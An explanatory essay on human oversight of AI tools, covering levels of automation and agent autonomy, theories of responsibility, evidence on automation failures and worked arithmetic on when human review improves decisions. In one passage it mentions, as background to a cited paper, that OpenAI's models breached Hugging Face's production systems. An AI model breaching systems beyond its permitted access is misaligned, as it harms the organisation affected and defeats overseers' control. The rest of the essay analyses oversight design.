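# Human in the Loop: Degree of Automation, Human Review and Responsibility for AI Tools

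## What does it mean to say that AI is a tool and a human is in the loop?

A human is in the loop of an automated system when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. In AI policy, the phrase usually belongs to a larger view that AI is a tool, that the risk of using it depends on how much of a task people hand over and how closely they keep checking, and that whoever keeps control should answer for what happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds much of this view in governance frameworks, which expect people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decision. The three researchers, two of whom work at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, doubt that this arrangement works as promised.

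For example, a benefits office that receives more claims than its staff can read closely might buy software that scores each claim for the likelihood of error or fraud. A caseworker reads the file, looks at the score and signs the decision. The software gives a high score to the claim of a man whose working hours change from week to week, and the caseworker wrongly refuses it.

The office could use the same software differently without changing its code. It could show the caseworker the score only after she has formed her own view. It could have the software draft the refusal letter, so that she only has to click to approve it. It could let the software pay and refuse claims by itself while a supervisor watches on a screen and can stop it. Or it could do this without a supervisor and learn of mistakes when claimants appeal.

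### Who decides and who watches

As long as the caseworker signs, the software is decision support, meaning it gives advice, scores or drafts to a person who makes the final decision. The caseworker is in the loop as the reviewer, the person who checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can change or reject it. The supervisor at the screen is on the loop, because the system acts by itself while he monitors it and can intervene. Without him, people are out of the loop, and no one approves or monitors the decisions as the software makes them. Each step from in the loop to out of the loop raises the degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does across gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Researchers have built several scales to measure this.

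The caseworker's use of the AI system involves two organisations. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, here the benefits office, uses it. With a chatbot or a coding assistant, one person often has more than one role. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who wants the work done must then also check it, so the user is also the overseer.

Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave a medical example on the institute's podcast in 2026. An AI system examines a lung scan for cancer, and a trained radiologist or oncologist checks its recommendation because it may be wrong. Laux called such people a last line of defence. He also said that when a system acts on its own recommendations to pursue a goal with many steps, the person usually moves from in the loop to on the loop.

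*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises the usual scales of autonomy for assuming a single loop, with people either inside or outside it. Real organisations have several loops. A manager at the benefits office who sets the score above which a claim counts as suspect affects thousands of refusals without signing any. The caseworker who signs them may have no say over the threshold. She is then in the loop for individual claims but not for the rule that flags them, and the statement that "a human reviews each decision" covers only her review of the claims.

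Some of the confusion is historical. Mitchell and colleagues describe separate origins of the phrase that have since merged. In aviation, the human in the loop was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was someone who had to authorise a consequential action. Machine-learning engineers used the phrase for people whose feedback helps to train a model further, including workers who label data. A pilot has to notice trouble and take over quickly, an officer needs the authority to refuse, and someone labelling data needs neither. A company could therefore truthfully say that it keeps humans in the loop, in the engineers' sense, even if nobody looks at the claimant's file.

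Even a reviewer with full authority is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough independent checking.

### Four senses of responsibility

People understand the question of who is responsible for the wrong refusal in different ways. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four questions: who caused the harm, who had a duty connected with it, who is morally responsible, and who is legally liable.

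Causing a harm is the broadest of these. Porter and colleagues use a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three conditions were together enough for the refusal: the software's high score, the office's instruction to refuse high-scoring claims unless the file clears them, and the caseworker's failure to spot the explanation in the file. Suppose also that without any one of them, the other two would not have been enough. Each is then a cause, including the software's score, and nobody has to decide which mattered most.

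Duties come with roles. The caseworker ought to read the file, the office ought to train her and give her enough time to read it, and the provider arguably ought to have tested the software on people with irregular hours. A person can breach a duty without causing harm, for example when a caseworker signs a refusal without reading the file and the refusal happens to be right.

Deserving blame and owing compensation are further matters, and they are separate from each other. Compensation is the part of legal liability that the claimant probably cares about most. Trystan Goetze, a philosopher of computing, recalls in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that Helen Nissenbaum proposed holding software developers strictly liable in the 1990s, as the law can hold makers of hazardous materials liable for harm even when they did nothing technically wrong. Under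 a rule like that, a provider could owe the claimant money even if no one in the company deserved blame.

Goetze sets out two conditions that philosophers usually require for blame. The person must have controlled the actions that caused the harm (the control condition) and must have been in a position to know what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Goetze applies both to a bank loan. A human loan officer who turns someone down can explain the decision, and the applicant can dispute it or go to a supervisor. If the bank hands the decision wholly to a computer, perhaps no person controlled that particular refusal, and if the system is too complex to explain, perhaps no one could have predicted it either. A harm for which no person meets these conditions is called a responsibility gap.

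The caseworker's signature may solve only part of this problem. She has control, because no refusal goes out without her, but she may not know enough to judge the case. If the screen shows only a score of 87, she knows that the software found something but not what. If it shows that the score is based on the claimant's changing hours, she can ring his employer and find out in five minutes that his shifts do vary.

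### The argument

Written out as an argument, the common view has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is a tool and has no responsibility of its own.
2. Its risk rises with the degree of automation.
3. Human review lowers that risk.
4. Responsibility follows control.

When a person reviews an AI tool's output, that person is responsible for the errors they miss. As human review decreases, this responsibility shifts to the deployer and the provider.

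The argument is attractive because it gives the deployer a reason to keep people involved, leaves no decision without someone to answer for it, and fits how people already think about a driver and a car. It is also more permissive than the older warning that Goetze quotes from a 1979 IBM presentation, which was that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The common view shares that premise but lets the computer decide, provided that some person or organisation takes the consequences.

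The two premises about risk are factual claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. If the software made fewer mistakes than tired caseworkers, more automation might reduce the number of wrong refusals. A reviewer could also make things worse by overruling the software more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Both possibilities are plausible, and only measurement can settle which holds in a given office. The scale of the harm matters too, since one flaw in a fully automated system affects every claim of the same kind.

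The claim that responsibility follows control is a moral one, and the problem with it is the word "control". The argument depends on an unstated step from "the caseworker reviews the decision" to "the caseworker controls it". Her signature shows that she had the authority to refuse the software's advice. Suppose that she has four minutes for each file and must justify any departure from the score to her manager in writing. She still has the authority, but it would be odd to say that she has much control. By the argument's own principle, responsibility should then move from her to the office that set the pace, yet the conclusion is that she is responsible. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

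"Answers for" is just as loose, since it can mean taking the blame, paying compensation or having a duty. Control bears most directly on blame. Compensation may sensibly fall on whoever can pay, and duties begin long before anything goes wrong. The office does not have less responsibility whenever the caseworker has more. She can be at fault for signing carelessly while the office is fully at fault for buying software it never tested.

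### Who defends the tool view

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave an early and uncompromising defence of the view that AI is a tool. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) wrote that legal and moral responsibility for a robot's actions should be the same as for any other tool. Ordinarily the operator is at fault for the damage and gets the credit for the benefit. If bad manufacturing caused a malfunction, the maker may be at fault, and the operator can sue. The title is meant to provoke, and Bryson explains that by "slaves" she means servants whom people own. She holds people responsible because they design, make, own and operate robots. They set a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying how it acquires its intelligence, and either way the goals trace back to a human decision to build it.

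Bryson also worries about what happens to people and institutions when blame shifts to machines. Her example is an unstaffed railway station that works well on most days, perhaps selling tickets in more languages than a village clerk could. Then a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and no one is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. Automation has saved the company wages, but it has also lowered what anyone can expect of the company. Bryson uses the tool view to keep companies and commanders responsible, so it does not entitle a provider to say that the tool was fine and the user was careless.

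The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

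Their reasoning supports the link between automation and risk more than it supports any rule about blame. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, rather than when laboratories develop it, and that people can shape the result at many points along the way. The benefits office had such a choice when it decided what the software could do unsupervised. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges a limit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, which holds that the framework remains correct unless some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

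### Does the word "tool" still fit?

Most of the resistance to calling AI a tool comes from people who are thinking of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without being directed at each one. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office tells such an agent to clear the backlog. From that one instruction, the agent requests records from employers, splits the work among further agents, refuses some claims and writes to the claimants. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the objection in legal terms, arguing that commentators could say the harm from ordinary generative AI depended on the user, but that an agent is an actor in society and not merely a tool. *Operational Agency* (2026) sees the difficulty in causation, because the decisions of the agent and its subordinate agents obscure the connection between a user's general prompt and the eventual harm.

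*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people normally hold a machine's operator responsible, but an autonomous system may have no operator. Its owner might die while it keeps running, or might hide behind anonymous shell companies.

Bryson's position covers more than the word "tool" suggests. Her definition of a robot includes any artificial entity that turns perception into action in the real world, and in 2010 she already discussed digital agents that buy goods over the internet. In her view, the ability to act does not make something a responsible party. In a separate paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that AI's place in society is a moral decision that no discovery about the machines can settle. Showing that an agent plans well would therefore not refute her position.

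Porter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They report a consensus that AI systems lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires, and their own reason is that such systems cannot choose to act differently. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), written after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production systems, argues that a language model extends a plan from within. On this view, the model cannot take responsibility for the plan as its own because it cannot step back, find the plan absurd and question it.

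These replies seem strong on whether to blame the machine, but they do much less to show that anyone controls it. "AI is a tool" makes two claims: that the system bears no responsibility, and that it does what its operator directs, much as a hammer does. An agent can bear no responsibility and still not do what its operator directs. Porter and colleagues themselves name two features that set AI apart from typical tools. Machine learning lets a system reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes its outputs harder to predict, and people increasingly delegate decisions to it. These features weaken knowledge and control, both of which a person needs to deserve blame.

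One response is to assign responsibility by rule, without first finding someone who had control in the ordinary sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two models from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. Lawmakers could tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay judgments. Tying the agent to a human keeps it a tool in law, however independently it behaves. This also requires a way to tell whose agent it is, and Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems for this do not yet exist.

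## How is the degree of automation measured, and does risk rise with it?

To test whether risk rises with the degree of automation, researchers need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how a person and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms. It distinguished ten levels, which later researchers usually list roughly as follows.

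1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to tell the person.
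10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

In the benefits office, software that drafts a refusal letter and waits for the caseworker's click works at level 5. If it sends the letter at five o'clock unless she stops it, it works at level 6. The two levels differ only in what happens when she does nothing. If she leaves forty drafts unread one afternoon, the forty claimants keep waiting at level 5 but are all refused at level 6. The change from level 5 to level 6 also moves her from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

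The ten levels mostly describe who chooses and who acts, not who collected the facts or worked out what they meant. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rate automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to an abnormal heartbeat, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug, or run the pump that delivers it. Any of these can be heavily automated while a doctor does the next.

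Each function also has its own levels of automation. NASA training slides give the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. It can display all nearby traffic, or it can take over more of the pilot's assessment by displaying only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. It can also offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or order a climb.

When researchers rate automation on four functions instead of one scale, they cannot always say which of two systems is more automated. For example, one office might buy software that gathers and analyses every record but recommends nothing, while another buys software that reads only part of the file but recommends a decision. The first system automates more of the information gathering and analysis, and the second automates more of the decision, so neither is more automated overall. Researchers can safely rank one system above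 another only when it is at least as automated on all four functions and more automated on at least one.

Several airlines wrote their cockpit policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and later dropped it, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations did not fit the scale. The airlines instead let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

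### Who watches the road?

Driving has kept its ladder. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car, but the driver must take over when it asks |
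| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can reach safety without help | The car |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The car |

Between levels 2 and 3, the car takes over the task of watching the road from the driver. Another motorist might not notice the difference, since the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at both levels. But a driver who reads a message at level 2 is neglecting her duty, whereas level 3 is designed to allow this, provided that she responds when the car signals her to take over.

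*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, makes a similar distinction. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still has to attend to the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can do something else. With either system, drivers who do something else know less about what is happening around them than when they drive manually.

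Level 2 therefore asks people to watch closely while the car does most of the driving. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described this kind of job, observing that automation was giving more and more operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed earlier findings on whether drivers stop paying attention. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but studies disagreed about whether their mental workload differed from manual driving. Courts are now deciding who pays when a driver using such a system misses something.

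Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE levels also exclude automatic emergency braking and some lane-keeping aids. A car at level 0 can therefore brake without the driver's input, so its level can understate how much is automated in an emergency.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

It is harder to say what a level should measure for AI agents, because researchers do not agree on what an agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the agent's model, tools and request the same across levels. The request is to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

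At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She might analyse the data while the agent reads the literature, and she can take over its part at any time.

At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks her which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, although she may have no way to take over directly. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan only for information, picks the datasets itself, and contacts her when it needs a password or her confirmation of something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer who can read the agent's log, and her only control is an emergency off switch.

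*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses "autonomy" to mean an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which is one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent. A powerful agent that has to ask before every step has little autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense but may have a lot in Lassiter and Bent's.

Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure their levels. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator runs the tasks again and answers requests for approval, then adds consultation, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement with which the agent succeeds determines its level. An agent could fail the first run because it is not good enough or because its developer built it to stop and ask, and the success rate alone does not distinguish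 the two. Feng and colleagues also want a record of the help the user gave, which would make the reason easier to identify.

### Rating one agent on several scales

An agent that works alone may be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning what it can do. They describe an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can only use a calculator.

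Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a second five-level scale. At level 1, the agent only works with text it is given. At level 2, it has safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At level 3, it can read outside sources but change nothing. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft case note, and at level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A mistaken payment, for example, is no easier to recover when a supervisor has approved it.

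A third distinction comes from a company that uses agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. They compare this to an employee who could handle a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. Permission cannot exceed capability, and the company then lowers the permission until it can accept the risk.

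One of their systems repairs gaps in the data that sensors send from drilling sites. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", it detects a gap, looks for the cause in the logs and starts a repair job. A person approves the consequential steps, because a bad repair can corrupt data that depends on it. Zheng and colleagues give the first two ratings below. The other two come from applying the other scales' definitions.

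| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (Zheng and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | It turns a goal into steps and coordinates other agents |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | 3 of 5 | A person supervises, approves and can reverse |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | The user is an approver |
| Agency (Safin and Balta) | 4 or 5 of 5 | It depends on whether the company can undo a bad repair |

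The two middle rows describe the same working arrangement. Feng and colleagues put an approver one step from the top of their scale. Zheng and colleagues put supervised action in the middle because they reserve two higher levels for agents that pursue goals without step-by-step approval and agents that run whole operations under a policy. If a regulator banned agents "above level 3", the same system would be illegal on Feng and colleagues' scale but legal on Zheng and colleagues'.

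One response is to use many ratings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, the authority to act and the "blast radius", meaning how many people a failure could harm. A single score of 3 makes the whole system high risk, and so does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. This rule matters because an average can hide a serious danger. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages about 1.2, which looks low risk even if the 3 stands for irreversible harm.

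Liu and colleagues' rule can put very different systems in the same class. Safin and Balta describe one agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page without anyone approving them, and another that changes official records, but only when an official orders each step. Under the rule, both would probably be high risk, the first because it works alone and the second because its changes are hard to undo. Safin and Balta consider both workable in regulated settings, because each has a lot of either autonomy or agency but little of the other.

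### What happens when automation fails

None of these scales shows that risk rises from one level to the next. The main experimental evidence on whether it does comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did, with ties where a difference in performance was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, this counts the pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau runs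 from +1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better results in routine operation and somewhat less effort, but also with poorer situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what the system is doing) and worse results when people suddenly had to do the job themselves. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. Results varied a lot between experiments, particularly for situation awareness, which fell in five, did not change in four and improved in two.

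Onnasch and colleagues also suggest that the drawbacks of automation grow once it moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the tau for ordinary performance rose to +0.68 and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they still choose the action themselves. That is plausible, but the −0.90 seems to be the average of only two experiments, because the other four did not measure what happened after a breakdown. This is weak evidence for advising that people should always choose the action themselves.

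The performance results concern failures in which the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. The caseworker faces a different kind of failure, in which the software keeps running and gives her a wrong score that looks like all the others. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following bad advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so their evidence on catching wrong advice is the weaker and more mixed part of the study.

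Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation does not necessarily mean more risk overall. Suppose a more automated system prevents 2 wrong refusals per 100 claims at the benefits office on ordinary days, but causes 30 extra per 100 on days when it fails. If it fails on a share *p* of days, it prevents an average of 2(1 − *p*) wrong refusals per 100 claims and causes 30*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/32, or one day in sixteen. If the system fails less often than that, the office makes fewer mistakes in total, although its bad days are much worse. An office that could not cope with a single very bad day might still reasonably reject the system.

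The strongest criticism of the evidence is that it comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four experiments whose participants were not students. More automation had no effect on anything measured in air traffic controllers. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, and military personnel guiding simulated drones did worse. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, in which more automation made no difference to routine performance or workload but improved situation awareness.

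Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) developed the point in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Onnasch and three colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As their title indicates, they accepted part of the result, but they argued that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the study could show.

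Given this dispute, the lumberjack effect probably still holds for people with a few hours of training and remains an open question for experts in complex plants. A new caseworker using unfamiliar software may be more like the students than the nuclear operators. She also has less chance to practise once the software does the work, which is one of the ironies of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

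### Should there be a limit on autonomy?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control to an agent. In Safin and Balta's summary, the paper argues that semi-autonomous agents with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones.

The argument is stronger for long tasks. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. If a reviewer checks every step and catches and fixes half of the errors, that rises to about 61%. This assumes, probably unrealistically, that the reviewer never spoils a correct step and reads the hundredth as carefully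 as the first.

Those assumptions are the weakest part of the argument. Risk rises with every step up the scale only if the person at each lower level prevents more harm than she causes. Feng and colleagues allow that user intervention might sometimes make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow. They also think careful development of a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

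Some decisions, such as when a car should make an emergency stop, leave no time for a person to approve them. The best evidence that removing the human can reduce harm also comes from cars. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis at SAE level 4, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same cities. A crash rate per mile also avoids a problem with the laboratory studies, because it includes both ordinary trips and failures.

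The comparison has several limits. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the result depends on their estimate of the human crash rate, which is difficult to make because people do not report every minor crash. The cars drove only in areas the company had chosen. The study compared driverless cars with human driving in general, not with the same cars under a human supervisor, so it cannot show that a supervisor would have made them less safe.

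Deaths are rarer, so they are harder to assess. There are about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average human driving would be expected to lead to fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one. (At the human rate, the chance of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.25*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.4.) Waymo's cars have driven much further since that study, but a single death would raise the mileage required.

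These results are evidence against the claim that more automation always means more risk. They are much weaker evidence against the proposal of Mitchell and colleagues, which concerns agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A driverless taxi has one task in a mapped area, and its makers can measure failure by counting crashes. An agent told to clear a backlog of claims has no such boundary, and finding out how often it was wrong may take months of appeals.

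### Stakes, scale and reversibility

An agent's level of autonomy also leaves out most of what determines the harm from a mistake. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI coding agent that saves changes to a shared code store, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. Both might act without asking, but the coding agent's mistake may waste an afternoon, while the other agent's could injure someone before anybody can intervene.

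Designers can sometimes make an action reversible. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft record and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. The benefits office could hold every refusal as a draft for a week and continue paying the claimant meanwhile. The software would be just as automated, but the claimant would lose no money if someone found a mistake during that week.

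Claims of reversibility need checking, though. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. At first an expert approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, partly because recipients can correct mistakes. But nobody can unsend an email, and a letter might sit in the wrong inbox past its deadline. The rating also depends on recipients noticing mistakes, so they do some of the checking the expert used to do.

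Using one system for every decision can concentrate errors on the same people, even when it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of 50,000 claims, or 2,500, and software wrongly refuses 2%, or 1,000. Automating the office reduces the total harm. However, caseworkers make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one of them misjudges might be approved by another. The software may refuse nearly everyone with irregular hours, in every branch and on every attempt, which leaves those people worse off than before.

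A mistake in a rule can have the same effect. Safin and Balta's other example matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent converts each programme's written criteria into rules a computer can run, and no person signs off each rule. Applicants can check the description of their own project before the search, and the system tells them when it cannot confirm that they qualify. Neither safeguard would necessarily reveal that the agent had misread a criterion, which would affect everyone who might have applied.

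### When advice decides

At the lower end of the scales, the label "advisory" can make a system look less automated than it is. Zheng and colleagues describe a second ExxonMobil system, which helps oil and gas well engineers who have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The company thinks the system could carry out tasks under supervision but allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. The system would be at level 4 at most on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since people make and carry out every decision.

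Under Parasuraman and colleagues' four-function scheme, the same system is highly automated in gathering and analysing information. If it leaves out a report of a cracked valve and the engineer reads only what it brings up, she won't consider the valve in her decision. The system will have largely determined the outcome without recommending anything about the valve.

Zheng and colleagues recognise that advice can make human decisions worse, but they prefer an advisory role because a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before it is acted on. In the same case, they note that there is no external record for checking the system's outputs, so the engineer has to rely on her own judgement and experience. These may well be enough for her to reject an implausible pump size, but they are less likely to help her notice a report she never saw.

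An approval step can also be a weak safeguard. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once a user gives a simple approval, and they conclude that the risks are similar. Separately, the presence of an approval button does not show whether people read the requests carefully.

The benefits office could test how much its software influences decisions. If the caseworker follows the score in 990 of 1,000 files, that does not show that the software is deciding, because she might have reached the same conclusions without it. The office could give copies of the same files to other caseworkers and show the score to only some of them. If those who see the score refuse far more of the high-scoring claims, the software is deciding some of those cases, even though a person signs every letter.

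## When can a human reviewer improve on the AI alone?

Whether a human reviewer improves on the AI alone depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often she corrects its wrong outputs, and how often she changes right outputs to wrong ones.

Suppose the software at the benefits office makes yes-or-no decisions on claims, and the caseworker reviews them all. Let *a* be the share of claims that the software gets right. Her catch rate, *s*, is the share of its errors that she corrects. Her false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. The software is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of claims, so she corrects (1 − *a*)*s* of all claims. It is right in a share *a*, so she spoils *af*. Her review therefore changes the share of correct decisions by

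(1 − *a*)*s* − *af*

This is positive only if *f* is below *s*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

A caseworker reviews 1,000 claims decided by software. She corrects half of the software's errors (*s* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions (*f* = 0.05). If the software is 90% accurate, it makes 100 errors. She corrects 50 of them and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct decisions, a net gain of 5 correct decisions. If the software is 98% accurate, it makes 20 errors. She corrects 10 of them and wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 correct decisions, a net loss of 39. Her skill is the same in both cases, but her review makes the results worse in the second because the software makes fewer errors for her to correct and she wrongly overrides slightly more correct decisions.

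For this caseworker, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of *s*/(*s* + *f*), or about 91%. Above that, the office gets more decisions right without her. At 98%, even if she caught all 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, she would wrongly override 49 correct ones. To break even at her current rate of catching errors, she could wrongly override at most about 1% of correct decisions, or about 2% if she caught every error.

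Even where review helps, the gain may be small for the work involved. At four minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 files takes about 67 hours. With the 90% accurate software, that is more than 13 hours for each additional correct decision.

The formula is simplest for yes-or-no decisions because reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. If the caseworker sets an amount of money, she may notice that the software's figure is wrong but replace it with another wrong figure, and that would not count towards her catch rate.

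### Some mistakes cost more than others

Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the caseworker reviews only the refusals that the 98% accurate software proposes. In 1,000 of these, she correctly approves 10 people who were entitled to benefits and wrongly approves 49 who were not. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than 4.9 times as bad as a wrong payment. In general, a wrong refusal has to be more than *af*/((1 − *a*)*s*) times as bad. This threshold rises as the software improves, and would be 9.9 at 99% accuracy.

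Many people would accept a ratio of 5, since a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for food, but official measures may use a lower one. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, calculates each state's payment error rate by adding the dollars it overpaid to the dollars it underpaid. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). A state agency that employed our caseworker would therefore have a financial reason to drop her review, even if it helped people the software wrongly refused.

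The single ratio also works only because she reviews just the refusals. If she reviewed approvals too, some of her corrections would stop wrong payments and some of her mistakes would be wrong refusals. The office would then need a catch rate and a false override rate for refusals, and another pair for approvals.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The office can often do better by sending the caseworker fewer files. Suppose the 98% accurate software marks 100 of the 1,000 claims as doubtful, and 12 of its 20 errors are among them. With the same catch rate and false override rate, the results are as follows.

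| Claims | AI errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 12 | 6 | 4.4 | +1.6 |
| 900 unflagged | 8 | 4 | 44.6 | −40.6 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 49 | −39 |

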